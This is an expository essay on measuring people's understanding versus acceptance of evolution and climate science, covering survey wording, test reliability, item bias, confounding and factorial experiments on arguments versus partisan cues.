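The largest study of students, *Exploring patterns of evolution acceptance, evolution understanding, and religiosity* (Aini et al., 2024), surveyed 11,409 students in college biology courses across 14 American states before their lessons on evolution. The students marked 13 statements as true or false, such as "Evolution is a linear progression from primitive to advanced species" (false), or said they didn't know. They then rated their agreement with statements about different kinds of evolution on a scale from 1 to 5. Average agreement was over 4.2 for small changes within a species, 3.67 for the shared ancestry of humans and other apes,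 and 3.24 for the shared ancestry of all life.

Students who understood evolution better tended to accept it more, but this link was weaker among more religious students. For the evolution of new species, Aini and colleagues estimate that among the least religious students, one with every answer right would score 1.22 points higher on acceptance than one with every answer wrong. Among the most religious, the difference was 0.83 points. For the shared ancestry of all life, the difference among the most religious was about zero. Stewart, who analysed nearly the same data, found that understanding accounted for 15% of the variation in acceptance of human evolution among the least religious students and 3% among the most religious.

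One interpretation is that devout students learn the theory and then side with their church. But the quiz produced only one overall score, so Aini and colleagues could not tell what students knew about the shared ancestry of all life, and only two statements measured whether students accepted it. A student could do well on the quiz without ever having met the evidence for shared ancestry. The pattern also may not hold everywhere, since Stewart cites a study of German secondary pupils in which the link was stronger among the more religious.

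*Acceptance and knowledge of evolutionary theory among third-year university students in Spain* (Gefaell, Prieto and colleagues, 2020) tested almost 1,000 students of biology, chemistry, history and English. Their acceptance of evolution averaged 87 out of 100, but their knowledge of it averaged only 5.4 out of 10. With the other factors held constant, acceptance correlated somewhat more strongly with knowledge (0.33) than with religiosity (−0.23). The correlation with religiosity may have been weak because the researchers measured religiosity only by whether students usually attended services.

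Salazar-Enriquez, Guzman-Sepulveda and Peñaloza (2023), in *Understanding and acceptance of the theory of evolution in high school students*, gave the same ten-question quiz to 370 pupils at private schools in Monterrey, Mexico. The average score was 4.5, and the correlation between scores and acceptance of evolution was 0.34.

The quiz was unreliable in both countries. Researchers usually measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 if people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. It was 0.77 for the test by Weisberg and colleagues, but 0.42 for the quiz in Spain and 0.38 in Mexico. A standard formula estimates how strong the correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable:

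corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the quiz × reliability of the acceptance scale)

For Mexico, where the acceptance scale had a reliability of 0.87, this gives 0.34 / √(0.38 × 0.87), or about 0.59. That would be a strong link, but the correction assumes that the ten questions measure a single thing. If they measure several unrelated bits of knowledge, 0.59 is not the correlation between acceptance and a single kind of understanding.

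Giving the test to experts also helps. Shtulman's three biologists scored between 28 and 30 out of 30. Gefaell and colleagues gave their quiz to about 50 university teachers, most of them biologists, who averaged 7.6 out of 10. Some of the quiz questions are probably bad, since even these specialists lost about a quarter of the marks.

Questions about acceptance can also give misleading results. In Mexico, over 55% of pupils agreed that species look the same today as they always have, while more than 80% agreed that living things will keep changing. Salazar-Enriquez and colleagues attribute this to statements that someone who accepts evolution has to reject, which confuse some people and are wrongly accepted by others who tick "agree" for everything. A researcher should test such statements first and check whether the same people contradict themselves.

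### Knowing the theory and knowing the evidence

A historian of astronomy can explain how Ptolemy thought the planets moved around the Earth without believing he was right. Similarly, a high mark on any of these quizzes shows that Carl knows what biologists say about evolution, but not that he knows why they say it, so it cannot establish that anyone accepts evolution because of the evidence.

The Mexican results suggest that people can have one kind of knowledge without the other. Two of the ten questions concerned evidence, one of them genetic evidence for a common ancestor, and 58% or 59% of pupils got each of them right. For seven of the other eight, which covered topics such as mutation and the definition of natural selection, the figure was between 26% and 45%. Many pupils may, as Ruth might, know some of the evidence that species share ancestors while misunderstanding how species change.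 But two multiple-choice questions are too few to be sure, and they may have been easier than the others.

A better test would add questions on each part of understanding the evidence, as in the last three rows of the table. The examples cover three claims, including one that people in both American parties resist.

| | Whales descend from land mammals | People are causing most of the current warming | The genetically modified food on sale is safe to eat |
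|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim means | Did individual whales change, or did populations change over generations? | Which gas from burning coal and oil traps heat? | How does a modified crop differ from an ordinary one? |
| What researchers observed | What hind limbs did early whales have? | Did the upper atmosphere warm or cool as the surface warmed? | How healthy were animals that ate modified feed? |
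| Why it supports the claim | Why would small hind legs be surprising in an animal whose ancestors had always lived at sea? | Why would a brighter sun not produce this pattern? | Why compare them with animals on the same diet without the modification? |
| What would count against it | Would a whale skeleton older than any land mammal be a problem? | What if the upper atmosphere had warmed as well? | What if the animals on modified feed fell ill more often in trial after trial? |

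Existing quizzes mostly use questions like those in the top row. People may still be able to answer the second row from memory, since Ruth, for example, may have heard about whales' legs on television. The lower two rows are harder to answer from memory, particularly if people have to write their answers rather than choose them.

The researcher can also use likelihood ratios to mark the third row. She tells Ruth and Carl that early whales had small hind legs, then asks each of them how probable this would be if whales descended from land mammals and how probable if they did not. Ruth might answer 0.8 and 0.01, a ratio of 80. If Carl answers 0.5 and 0.5, because he thinks God could have given whales legs anyway, the ratio is 1. Carl knows the fact as well as Ruth does but does not count it as evidence. The researcher should record that separately from ignorance, because more facts of the same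 kind would not change Carl's mind.

### Asking people for their reasons

Researchers can also ask open-ended questions. Shtulman asked undergraduates why they believed in electrons, evolution and four other scientific ideas, and they mostly cited a source. He also asked what evidence might change their minds. In 39% of their answers they named a source, as in "if a bunch of scientists got together and proved they didn't exist". In 30% they described a finding, such as an atom without electrons. In 21% they said nothing could change their minds, and over half of the students gave this answer for at least one of the six ideas.

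Students who answered one question with evidence tended to do the same on the other. Among the 65 students who took a short quiz about how science works, those with higher scores also tended to answer with evidence more often. These results suggest that Shtulman's questions measure something stable about a person, although this may be a habit of answering in a certain way rather than knowledge.

Students sometimes say that evidence exists without saying what it is. They did this in 15% of their reasons for scientific and supernatural beliefs combined, according to *Confidence without Competence in the Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Shtulman, 2010), an earlier report on the same project that used finer categories and a slightly smaller group. One student believed in X-rays because "there is scientific evidence proving their existence". Shtulman counted this as deference, which seems right,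 since the student is reporting that somebody else has evidence.

But the question "why do you believe it?" can miss what people understand. A student who knows the fossil evidence for evolution may name her teacher because that is how she came to believe in it. Researchers should therefore ask for her reasons first and then, separately, for the best evidence she can think of. If she gives good evidence only when they ask for it, she understands it but may not be relying on it.

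Researchers should not rely on people's ratings of their own understanding. In Shtulman's 2006 study, participants who wrongly thought that whole species transform themselves rated their grasp of natural selection at 3.4 out of 5. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they had to answer a specific question about the device. Rozenblit and Keil call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

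The ratings also fell for natural phenomena such as the tides, but much less or not at all for the capitals of countries, the plots of films, or procedures such as baking biscuits. People seem to judge fairly well whether they know a fact or a story, but less well whether they know how something works. One reason may be that people who can see the parts of a zip, or look them up, mistake this for knowing how it works. A researcher could ask Ruth to rate her understanding of evolution, write down how a land mammal's descendants came to live at sea, and then rate her understanding again. Her explanation is a better measure than her ratings, since a modest person's rating may fall even if she explained it well.

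### Showing people the evidence

All of these methods depend on what people remember. Someone who can't recall any fossil evidence might still judge a fossil sensibly if she saw it. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) tested a version of this ability in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*. They gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology plain-language descriptions of 27 well-known findings from psychology and related fields. Other scientists had since tried to replicate these findings by running the studies again, and the researchers asked participants which ones had replicated.

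People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Those who also learned the strength of the original evidence were right 67% of the time. Laypeople can therefore tell good findings from bad ones to some extent, and they do better with information about the evidence.

It is less clear that they were judging the evidence themselves. They reached 59% by judging how plausible the findings sounded. Plausibility is a reasonable guide to how people behave, because we have all spent our lives around other people. We have no such experience of whales evolving, and the woodpecker question shows how badly intuition can work there. The information about the strength of the evidence was a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio for a study's data, together with a description in words such as "moderate evidence". Anyone who trusted those words could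 improve without understanding anything about the study, in which case the extra eight points came from deferring to whoever had done the calculation.

To measure how well people judge evidence, a researcher would have to show them a study's results without its conclusion. Suppose two trials of a cough syrup both find that 60% of patients taking it recover within a week, against 50% of those not taking it. One trial had 40 patients and the other 4,000. People who can judge the evidence should be more confident in the larger trial, and more confident still if its patients were assigned the syrup at random. The researcher could then present the same figures as a study of genetically modified food or nuclear power, to see whether people who judged the syrup trials well do as well when they care about the answer.

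The researcher also has to separate skill from a habit of predicting success. If 14 of 27 findings replicated, a person who predicted success every time would be right 52% of the time without any judgement. The researcher can correct for this by comparing how often people predict success for findings that replicated and for findings that did not. Hoogeveen and colleagues made this comparison with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting faint signals in noise.

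### Which causes which

Suppose a researcher with an excellent test finds that people who understand the evidence accept evolution more often. Their understanding may have led them to accept it. But Ruth may also have accepted evolution as a child because her parents did, and then enjoyed books and programmes about it that Carl avoided. Weisberg and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot rule this out.

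A third factor may also produce both knowledge and acceptance. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, half went to schools with keen science teachers. At those schools, 70% of pupils learned enough to pass a test on evolution and 80% came to accept it. At the other schools, 30% passed and 40% accepted it. Within each kind of school, pupils who passed were no more likely to accept evolution than pupils who failed. Of the 100 people who passed, 68% accept evolution (56 from the schools with keen teachers and 12 from the others). Of the 100 who failed, 52% do (24 and 28). Comparing those who passed with those who failed would make knowledge appear to raise acceptance by 16 points, although it has no effect in this example.

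Statistical adjustment removes such a gap only if the researcher has measured its cause. Weisberg and colleagues adjusted for years of education, but not for how keen the teachers were or what people's parents believed. Pupils in Mexico did better on the quiz if their parents had been to university, so family background is a plausible hidden cause of knowledge. However, their acceptance did not differ clearly with their parents' education.

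Teaching people is a more direct way to find out. Biology students at the ten Spanish universities knew more about evolution where their degree covered more of it, which suggests that courses do teach it. It is less certain that courses increase acceptance. Weisberg and colleagues cite several studies in which college students accepted evolution more after lessons on it, and two with contrary results, including Bishop and Anderson's. In the study by Mead and colleagues, British pupils who learned genetics first understood evolution better but did not accept it more.

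If a lesson on fossils raises acceptance of evolution, the pupils may have been persuaded by the evidence or by the teacher's authority. A researcher can reduce this problem by randomly assigning classes to a lesson on the evidence or to one in which the teacher only reports that biologists accept evolution. If acceptance rises equally in both groups, the pupils probably did not need the evidence to be persuaded.

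## Separating what people know from the side they take

American surveys of scientific knowledge have long included a true-or-false statement that humans developed from earlier animal species. Answering "true" earns a point. Ruth gets the point, although she thinks animals grow thicker fur because they need it. Carl may know exactly what biologists say about human ancestry, but he answers "false" because he thinks they are wrong. The point may therefore reflect what people know, what they believe, or which side they want to be on.

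### How to show that a question is biased

Suppose a maths test for British and American pupils includes a question about cricket scores, and the British pupils do better on it. They may just be better at maths. To find out, the tester compares British and American pupils who got the same mark on the whole test. If the British pupils still do better on the cricket question, it must depend on something other than maths. Test designers call this pattern differential item functioning, and they say the question is biased against the pupils who do worse, whether or not its writer intended that. The other factor here is probably familiarity with cricket, but the tester would need evidence beyond this comparison to be sure.

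Kahan (2015), in *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, made this comparison for the evolution question. He gave about 2,000 American adults an 18-question test of science and reasoning. He then compared people whose religiosity was one standard deviation above average with people one standard deviation below, estimating how likely those with the same overall score were to get each question right. Among people with an average score, about 70% in both groups knew that electrons are smaller than atoms, and about 20% knew that nitrogen is the most common gas in the atmosphere. But 80% of the less religious group answered "true" to the evolution question, compared with about 30% of the more religious group.

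Religious people with higher test scores were no more likely to answer "true" to the evolution question. The test included a problem about how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, which people with average scores almost never solved. Someone who scored in the top 2% had about a 70% chance of solving it, but a religious person in that group had only about a 25% chance of answering "true" to the evolution question. Religious people scored slightly lower on the test overall, but this cannot explain the gap, because Kahan compared people with the same score.

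### Changing the question

Kahan also tried a version that began with the words "According to the theory of evolution". The gap between more and less religious people disappeared, and in both groups people with higher scores on the whole test were more likely to answer correctly. Carl can mark this version true without agreeing that humans evolved.

The US National Science Board compared several question wordings from a national survey in *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018). If a question measures knowledge of science, people who get it right should also do better on other science questions. The table shows how much better they did on a nine-point scale of factual knowledge.

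| Subject | Wording | Gap between those who got it right and those who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | "According to the theory of evolution" | 1.7 points |
| Evolution | Original statement about humans | 1.1 points |
| Evolution | Statement about elephants | 1.0 points |
| Big Bang | "According to astronomers" | 1.7 points |
| Big Bang | Original statement | 1.3 points |
| Big Bang | The universe is expanding | 1.0 points |

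The large gap here does not seem to arise mainly because the question is easy and the few people who get it wrong know very little. The elephant question is also easy, and its gap was the smallest of the three on evolution. *No Missing Link* cites an experiment in which 52% of people rejected human evolution but only 25% rejected elephant evolution, so about half of those who reject the original statement may object specifically to human ancestry.

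A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect of wording. Hodson, Bourne and colleagues (2026), in *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, surveyed 769 students at a religious university in the western United States, nearly all from the same conservative Christian church. The students rated their agreement with five statements about evolution on a six-point scale. Each statement began with "According to science" in two sections of a biology course, but not in two other sections. The average score was 24.2 out of 30 with the added words and 23.2 without them.

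A student gains one point by moving one step up the scale on one of the five statements. A one-point difference is about a third of a standard deviation, so if we picked one student at random from each group, the one who saw the added words would have the higher score only about 60% of the time. The two groups accepted evolution about equally, so they were probably similar to begin with. But each section received only one version, and with only four sections, some of the difference in scores could come from differences between the classes.

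In a separate national survey, Hodson and colleagues found that atheists and agnostics scored about two points higher than Christians and Jews on the same statements without the added words. Nobody gave the new wording to a non-religious group, whose scores might also have risen, so we can't conclude that better wording would halve this gap. The effect of the new wording may also have been smaller than Kahan's because his question was only about human ancestry, the part of evolution that many religious people find hardest to accept.

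### Whether the new wording gives the answer away

Someone who has never studied biology could guess that, according to the theory of evolution, humans evolved. The National Science Board acknowledges that mentioning scientists in a question may prompt correct answers for reasons other than knowledge. Kahan found that the question reworded with "according to the theory of evolution" was even easier than the one about electrons, so a correct answer is very weak evidence of what a person knows.

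A researcher can check for this by adding the same opening words to false statements, such as "According to the theory of evolution, giraffes grew longer necks because they needed them". If the opening words merely encourage people to answer "true", they will do so here as well. Ruth would probably answer "true" too, but because she misunderstands natural selection. The researcher should therefore also include some false statements without the opening words, and see whether adding the words makes people more likely to answer "true".

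Multiple-choice questions also reduce the problem, because "according to scientists" does not indicate which of four answers to choose. The evolution test in *No Missing Link* combined the two, so a hint in the wording is unlikely to explain why people who scored higher accepted evolution more often.

The old question was worse than the new one at identifying people who know a lot of science. This weakens one defence of the old question considered by the National Science Board, which is that someone who knows what scientists say about human ancestry and rejects it may misunderstand science more generally. If this were common, the old question should have done at least as well as the new one.

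### How many Americans accept evolution

Wording also affects surveys that ask people directly what they believe.

| Survey | Is there an answer in which God guided evolution? | Humans evolved | Humans did not evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2023–24 | Yes ("guided or allowed") | 80% | 17% |
| Gallup, 2024 | Yes ("guided") | 58% | 37% |
| Research Co., 2026 | No | 47% | 39% |

Most of the people who accepted evolution in the Pew and Gallup surveys believed God had a part in it. In Pew's survey, 47% of adults chose that answer and 33% said God had no role. In Gallup's, the figures were 34% and 24%. Research Co. made people choose between evolution and creation by God, and 14% said they were not sure.

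Other differences between the surveys may matter too. Gallup interviewed 1,024 adults by telephone, while most of Pew's 36,908 participants answered online or on paper. Pew Research Center (2025) warns that people answer some questions differently when they speak to an interviewer.

Random assignment removes this problem. *How highly religious Americans view evolution depends on how they're asked* (Funk, 2019) describes an experiment in which Pew randomly gave people different versions of the question. One group chose between three answers, including one in which God guided or allowed evolution. Another group first said whether humans had evolved, and only those who said yes could then say that God had a role. In the first group, 18% denied that humans had evolved, compared with nearly a third of the second, according to *Pew survey exposes Americans' complicated views on evolution and religion*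 (Genetic Literacy Project, 2019).

With the three-answer question, 58% of white evangelical Protestants and 66% of Black Protestants said that God had guided or allowed evolution, as Christianity Today reported in *Origins Opinion Surveys Evolve from ‘How’ to ‘Who’* (2019). Some of them might have rejected evolution in the other version to show loyalty to their faith. Others may have taken "evolved" to mean "evolved without God". Either explanation would fit the result, so the experiment shows that wording matters but not why.

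Changes over time are easier to interpret when a pollster keeps the same question. Gallup has asked the same question since 1982, and the share of creationists has fallen from a peak of 47% in 1999 to 37%. *Evolution Accepted by Majority of Americans at Last* reports that from 1985 to 2010, about as many Americans accepted as rejected the statement that humans developed from earlier species, and that acceptance became the majority view in 2016.

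### Kahan's climate test

Knowledge tests are harder to write for climate change because people who worry about it tend to agree with any alarming statement about it, including false ones. A test with only true alarming statements would make worried people look well informed, while a test with only false ones would make people who are not worried look well informed.

Kahan therefore mixed the two kinds, so that people could score well only by knowing which were true. He also began most statements with "Climate scientists believe that", hoping that people who reject human-caused warming would report what scientists think. One false statement was that sea levels would rise if the North Pole's ice cap melted. They would not, because the ice is already floating. The table gives his estimates for people with average test scores.

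| Answer | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity is causing most of the warming (own view) | 80% | 20% |
| Scientists believe warming will flood many coastal regions (correct) | Somewhat over 70% | 70% |
| Scientists believe warming will cause more skin cancer (incorrect) | 80% | 70% |
| Scientists believe melting North Pole ice would raise sea levels (incorrect) | About 90% | About 90% |

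Liberals and conservatives disagreed sharply about whether humans are warming the climate, but had similar ideas about what scientists think. People who believed in human-caused warming scored no better on a test of climate science than people who did not. On both sides, people who did well on a general science test tended to score higher on the climate test. Kahan concludes that the disagreement does not arise because one side knows less.

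The table also shows a weakness in Kahan's case. A conservative Republican with an average score was as likely to say, wrongly, that scientists expect warming to cause more skin cancer as to say, correctly, that they expect it to cause floods. Such a person seems to know only that scientists consider warming dangerous. Kahan accepts that most people on both sides answered from this general feeling, but he thinks citizens need to know only that scientists see a danger.

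It is less clear whether people on both sides know that scientists blame humans for the warming. The flooding statement assumes human-caused warming, so a person could agree with it while thinking scientists are divided over whether such warming is happening. Most people could name carbon dioxide as the gas that scientists hold responsible for rising temperatures, but they may have guessed, since the other choices were hydrogen, helium and radon. When asked directly in other surveys, people who reject human-caused warming have usually denied that scientists agree about it. Kahan thinks these people are expressing their identity, but they may be mistaken about what scientists think.

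None of the questions in the table covers scientists' evidence that humans are causing global warming. A test that did might still show that people who understand this evidence are more likely to accept human-caused warming.

### Paying people for correct answers

Researchers can also leave the question as it is and pay people to answer correctly. Suppose unemployment fell under a Democratic president. Some Republicans may stand by their party by saying it rose, just as some Democrats might under a Republican president. If they know the right answer, a small payment may persuade them to give it.

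Imagine that 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say that unemployment fell when nobody pays them, and 72% and 56% do when a correct answer earns a dollar. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 16, which is a reduction of

1 − 16/40 = 60%.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015) paid people small amounts for correct answers, which cut the gaps between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller amount for saying they did not know, the gaps shrank by about 80%. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore seems to have come from people showing support for their party or guessing in its favour.

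Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, found that paying people for correct answers narrowed the gaps between parties only modestly. The study also let people look for information before answering. Payment did not change which party's preferred news sources they chose, which suggests that people really expect their favoured sources to be right.

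Payment is harder to use for evolution. Carl may believe that humans did not evolve and that a university researcher will pay only for the answer "true". If he answers "true" for the money, he has shown that he can guess what the researcher thinks. The method works better for questions whose answers both sides can check. A researcher could ask people what percentage of climate scientists in a published survey blamed humans for the warming, and pay those who come close. If people who had denied any agreement among scientists then gave a high figure, Kahan's explanation of their denial would look much stronger. But payment may also make people think harder, so someone who changes their answer was not necessarily hiding what they knew.

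### Does belief measure who people are?

Kahan argues more broadly that asking people whether they believe in evolution or human-caused warming measures who they are rather than what they know. Part of his evidence is that people's ratings of the risk from global warming correlated with their political outlook at −0.65. This is about as strong as the correlation between the two questions he used to measure that outlook, one on party and one on ideology (0.64), so he could have used the climate question to measure people's politics.

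Knowledge also doesn't explain which subjects divide the parties. Kahan notes that Americans know no more about X-rays than about radiation from nuclear power, but only nuclear power is politically divisive. In four counties of south-east Florida, residents were as divided over global warming as the rest of the country. Their local governments still adopted a joint climate plan with 110 measures, which both Republicans and Democrats supported. Kahan thinks people could use climate science there because the planning did not require them to take sides. It may also have helped that the area faces rising seas and that officials, rather than the general public, approved the plan.

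But Carl may sincerely believe that humans did not evolve. A historian can explain Ptolemy's astronomy and sincerely think it wrong. If religious people knew the theory of evolution but sincerely thought it false, Kahan's new wording would also make the gap on the evolution question disappear. His experiment therefore separates what people know from what they say they believe, but it does not show whether they sincerely hold those beliefs or are expressing their identity.

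The strong correlation with politics does not separate them either. People in the same party often share news sources, and would hold similar beliefs if they deferred to those sources. Beliefs about the climate have also changed since Kahan's 2014 survey, in which 58% of people on the right-leaning half of his scale said there was no solid evidence that the Earth was warming. NCSE's *Majorities in all religious groups acknowledge Earth is warming, new survey shows* reports that only 11% of all American adults said this in 2023–24, although another 20% were not sure. The share of Republicans who blame humans is about as low as it was among Kahan's right-leaning participants. Many people may have changed their minds about the warming because of the evidence, or their party may have begun to stress natural causes instead.

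Kahan's claim that belief in evolution is unrelated to understanding it has not held up either. *No Missing Link* found a link between the two that remained after adjustment for religion and politics, which we would not expect if people's answers about belief showed only their religious or political identity.

His narrower claim, that asking people what they believe is a poor way to measure what they know, has much better support. At the university that Hodson and colleagues studied, final-year biology students rank in the 96th percentile nationally on a test section covering evolution and ecology, but they score only 60–75% on measures of acceptance. A researcher who used acceptance to measure these students' knowledge would badly underestimate it.

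### Teaching that reduces the conflict

Kahan advises biology teachers not to make belief in evolution the aim of their lessons, because religious students may then feel they have to choose between the subject and their faith. Some teachers go further and try to reduce the conflict, for example by mentioning religious scientists who accept evolution or telling students they are free to make up their own minds.

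Aini, Supriya and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education*, surveyed 6,719 students in 55 college biology courses before and after their lessons on evolution. Students who felt that the instructor had left it to them to decide whether to accept evolution accepted human evolution more after the lessons, even when the researchers adjusted for their earlier acceptance. Among highly religious Christians, acceptance was also higher if they had noticed examples of religious people who accept evolution. These examples made no clear difference to other students.

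Both associations were small. The researchers converted students' answers about the teaching into units called logits. Each additional logit for freedom to decide was associated with a 0.08-point increase in acceptance, and each additional logit for religious examples with a 0.04-point increase among highly religious Christians. Because the researchers did not assign students to different kinds of teaching, growing acceptance of evolution may instead have led students to feel less pressure from the instructor or take more notice when she mentioned a Christian biologist.

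The result for religious examples fits identity expression, since a devout student who learns that other Christians accept evolution no longer has to reject it to show that she is one of them. She may also be deferring to people she trusts because they share her faith. The result for freedom to decide is harder to explain this way, because it was about as strong among non-religious students, who had no such conflict. Students of all kinds may resist pressure, or those who liked their instructor may have given her better ratings and been more willing to believe her.

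Aini, Supriya and colleagues call for experiments that randomly assign students to lessons that differ in only one respect. A researcher could record a lecture on whale fossils in two versions, one of which adds that the lecturer is a practising Christian. Afterwards, students would say whether they accept evolution and take a quiz on what biologists think and why. If the remark raised acceptance but not quiz scores, a better understanding of the fossils probably would not explain the increase.

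## Varying the argument and the source independently

The two versions of the whale lecture would differ only in what students learn about the lecturer. The researcher could also record a lecture with a weaker argument about the same fossils and give it the same two introductions. This would be a factorial experiment, which varies two or more things independently to measure the effect of each. If she compared only a strong argument from a Christian with a weak one from an atheist, she could not tell whether the argument or the lecturer had changed students' minds.

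### How the design works

Suppose the claim is that the genetically modified maize on sale is safe to eat. The strong argument describes ten trials in which animals fed on modified maize stayed as healthy as animals fed on ordinary maize. The weak argument is that a farmer has fed modified maize to his cows for years without trouble. The researcher first asks people which news outlets they trust and distrust. She then randomly decides which argument each person reads, and whether it appears under the name of an outlet they trust or one they distrust. Ruth and Carl can both read the same argument under a trusted name, even though they trust different outlets. Everyone rates how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after reading. The table gives two invented sets of results, measured as the rise in this rating.

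| Argument | Outlet | Gain if the two effects add up | Gain if trust acts as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Trusted | 12 | 12 |
| Strong | Distrusted | 9 | 2 |
| Weak | Trusted | 5 | 4 |
| Weak | Distrusted | 2 | 2 |

Where the effects add up, the effect of the argument is the average gain from strong arguments minus the average gain from weak ones:

(12 + 9)/2 − (5 + 2)/2 = 7

The effect of the source is the average gain under a trusted name minus the average gain under a distrusted one:

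(12 + 5)/2 − (9 + 2)/2 = 3

A better argument adds 7 points whichever outlet prints it (12 − 5 or 9 − 2). Statisticians would say there is no interaction, meaning that the effect of the argument does not depend on the outlet, or vice versa.

Where trust acts as a gate, a better argument is worth 8 points in a trusted outlet and nothing in a distrusted one, so the interaction is

(12 − 4) − (2 − 2) = 8.

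The average effect of the argument is now 4 points, but no reader in either situation responds by 4 points. The researcher should therefore report all four results, not just the averages. A gate also doesn't prove that people are being unreasonable. If Carl thinks an outlet makes up its animal trials, he has no reason to care how many it reports.

If everybody judged the evidence for themselves, only the argument would matter, and if everybody deferred, only the outlet would. Effects of 7 and 3 are harder to interpret. They could mean that everybody gives some weight to both, or that some people follow the argument and others follow the outlet. For example, suppose everybody gains 2 points just from thinking about the claim again, 70% of people gain 10 more from a strong argument whatever the outlet, and the other 30% gain 10 more from a trusted outlet whatever the argument. The averages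 would again be exactly 12, 9, 5 and 2. To tell the two situations apart, the researcher has to give each person several claims, with different combinations of argument and outlet, and see whether the same people follow the outlet every time. She also needs a group that reads nothing about the claim, because some people change their answer just from being asked twice.

### Party endorsements against the content of a policy

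The best-known experiment of this kind found a large source effect. In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave American students with strong political views an invented newspaper report on a state welfare plan. The generous version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance and a guaranteed job afterwards. The stringent version paid $250 a month and stopped for good after 18 months. The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. The table shows the students' average support, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

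| Plan | Supported by | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent | Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous | Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent | Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

By the same calculation as in the maize example, their own party's support added 2.3 points for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives. The content of the plan made a difference of less than half a point in either group, and conservatives slightly preferred the generous version. Cohen concludes that content had no persuasive effect once students knew where their party stood.

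In the table, however, both groups of students liked the generous version better, by more than a point, when Republicans supported the plan, and leaned towards the stringent version when Democrats supported it. The students had evidently noticed what was in the plan, and they approved of it more when its supporters were acting out of character. Cohen suggests that people may prefer moderates, read surprising messages more carefully, or trust those who speak against their usual bias. Trusting such speakers would be sensible, for the same reason that Carl should take notice when his radio host stops attacking the weedkiller. Petrova (2026), in *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims*, describes two experiments that give some support to the second explanation. Readers thought harder, and got better at spotting false statements, when a story contradicted what they expected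 from the outlet.

Cohen also tested what students thought when they weren't told their party's position. Among another 54 liberal students, those who weren't told preferred the generous plan (4.75 against 3.31). Those who read that Democrats supported the stringent plan and Republicans the generous one preferred the stringent plan (5.00 against 3.20). Students who said they knew a lot about welfare were just as likely to follow their party.

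People who knew their party's position still read the details. In a later experiment with conservatives, those who knew it remembered 9.8 details of the plans on average, compared with 10.1 for those who did not. Students in the first experiment denied that their party had much influence on their opinion, rating it at 3.3 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the details of the plan. Ruth may also be wrong about why she accepts evolution.

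One weakness of Cohen's first experiments is that the argument changed along with the source. The report quoted a Democrat saying that the plan would ease the burden on the poor when Democrats supported it, and one dismissing it as a band-aid when they opposed it. Cohen therefore ran another test without the quotations, in which 29 liberals read about the generous plan. Learning that Democrats opposed it lowered their support from 5.20 to 4.07, a fall of 1.1 points, compared with about 1.6 points for the same plan in the version with quotations. With so few students, the difference between the two falls could easily be chance, but the endorsement clearly mattered on its own.

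Two much larger experiments got the opposite result. Bullock's *Online Appendix to “Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate”* (2011) describes newspaper articles about a plan either to expand or to cut Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The articles gave the same reasons for and against each plan whichever party supported it, which fixes the problem with Cohen's quotations. Among the 2,473 American adults in one experiment and 3,713 in the other, swapping the parties' positions moved opinions by 9–11% of the scale, while changing the plan from an expansion to a cut moved them by 21–28%. Bullock calculates that swapping the parties' positions moved Cohen's students by 25–43%.

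Both results are probably right for the people and articles involved. Cohen had selected committed partisans and gave them one or two paragraphs on the policy, whereas Bullock's participants read about ten. The appendix also lists an older study by Riggle and colleagues, in which students judged political candidates. When they read about a single candidate, his voting record moved their approval by 23% and his party moved it by 3%. When they compared two candidates, voting records moved approval by only 1–2% and party moved it by 10%. So there is no general answer to whether arguments or sources matter more. A researcher who compares a very good argument with a terrible one, under two outlets that people trust about equally, will find that arguments matter more. The same researcher could find the reverse by using arguments of similar quality and outlets that people trust very differently.

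### When a party leader disagrees with the argument

The interaction is more informative because it shows whether people still listen to an argument when someone they favour opposes it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 24 political issues and 48 persuasive messages. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden each gave opinions on five of the issues. Before answering, they saw their own leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither.

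MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes a message that Trump voters read on one issue, whether the military should be allowed to use techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. The message cited a 2014 Senate report as evidence that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence, and ended with the claim that America was better than torture. Some of these voters also learned that Trump supported the techniques.

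Learning their leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the message did. But the message changed opinions by about as much whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. The two effects added up, as in the first set of maize results, with no sign that the leader's position blocked the message's effect. This held across the issues and across different groups of people.

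In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reproduced the main results and found that they held in several further checks. This makes mistakes in the analysis unlikely, but it cannot show that other messages would have worked as well.

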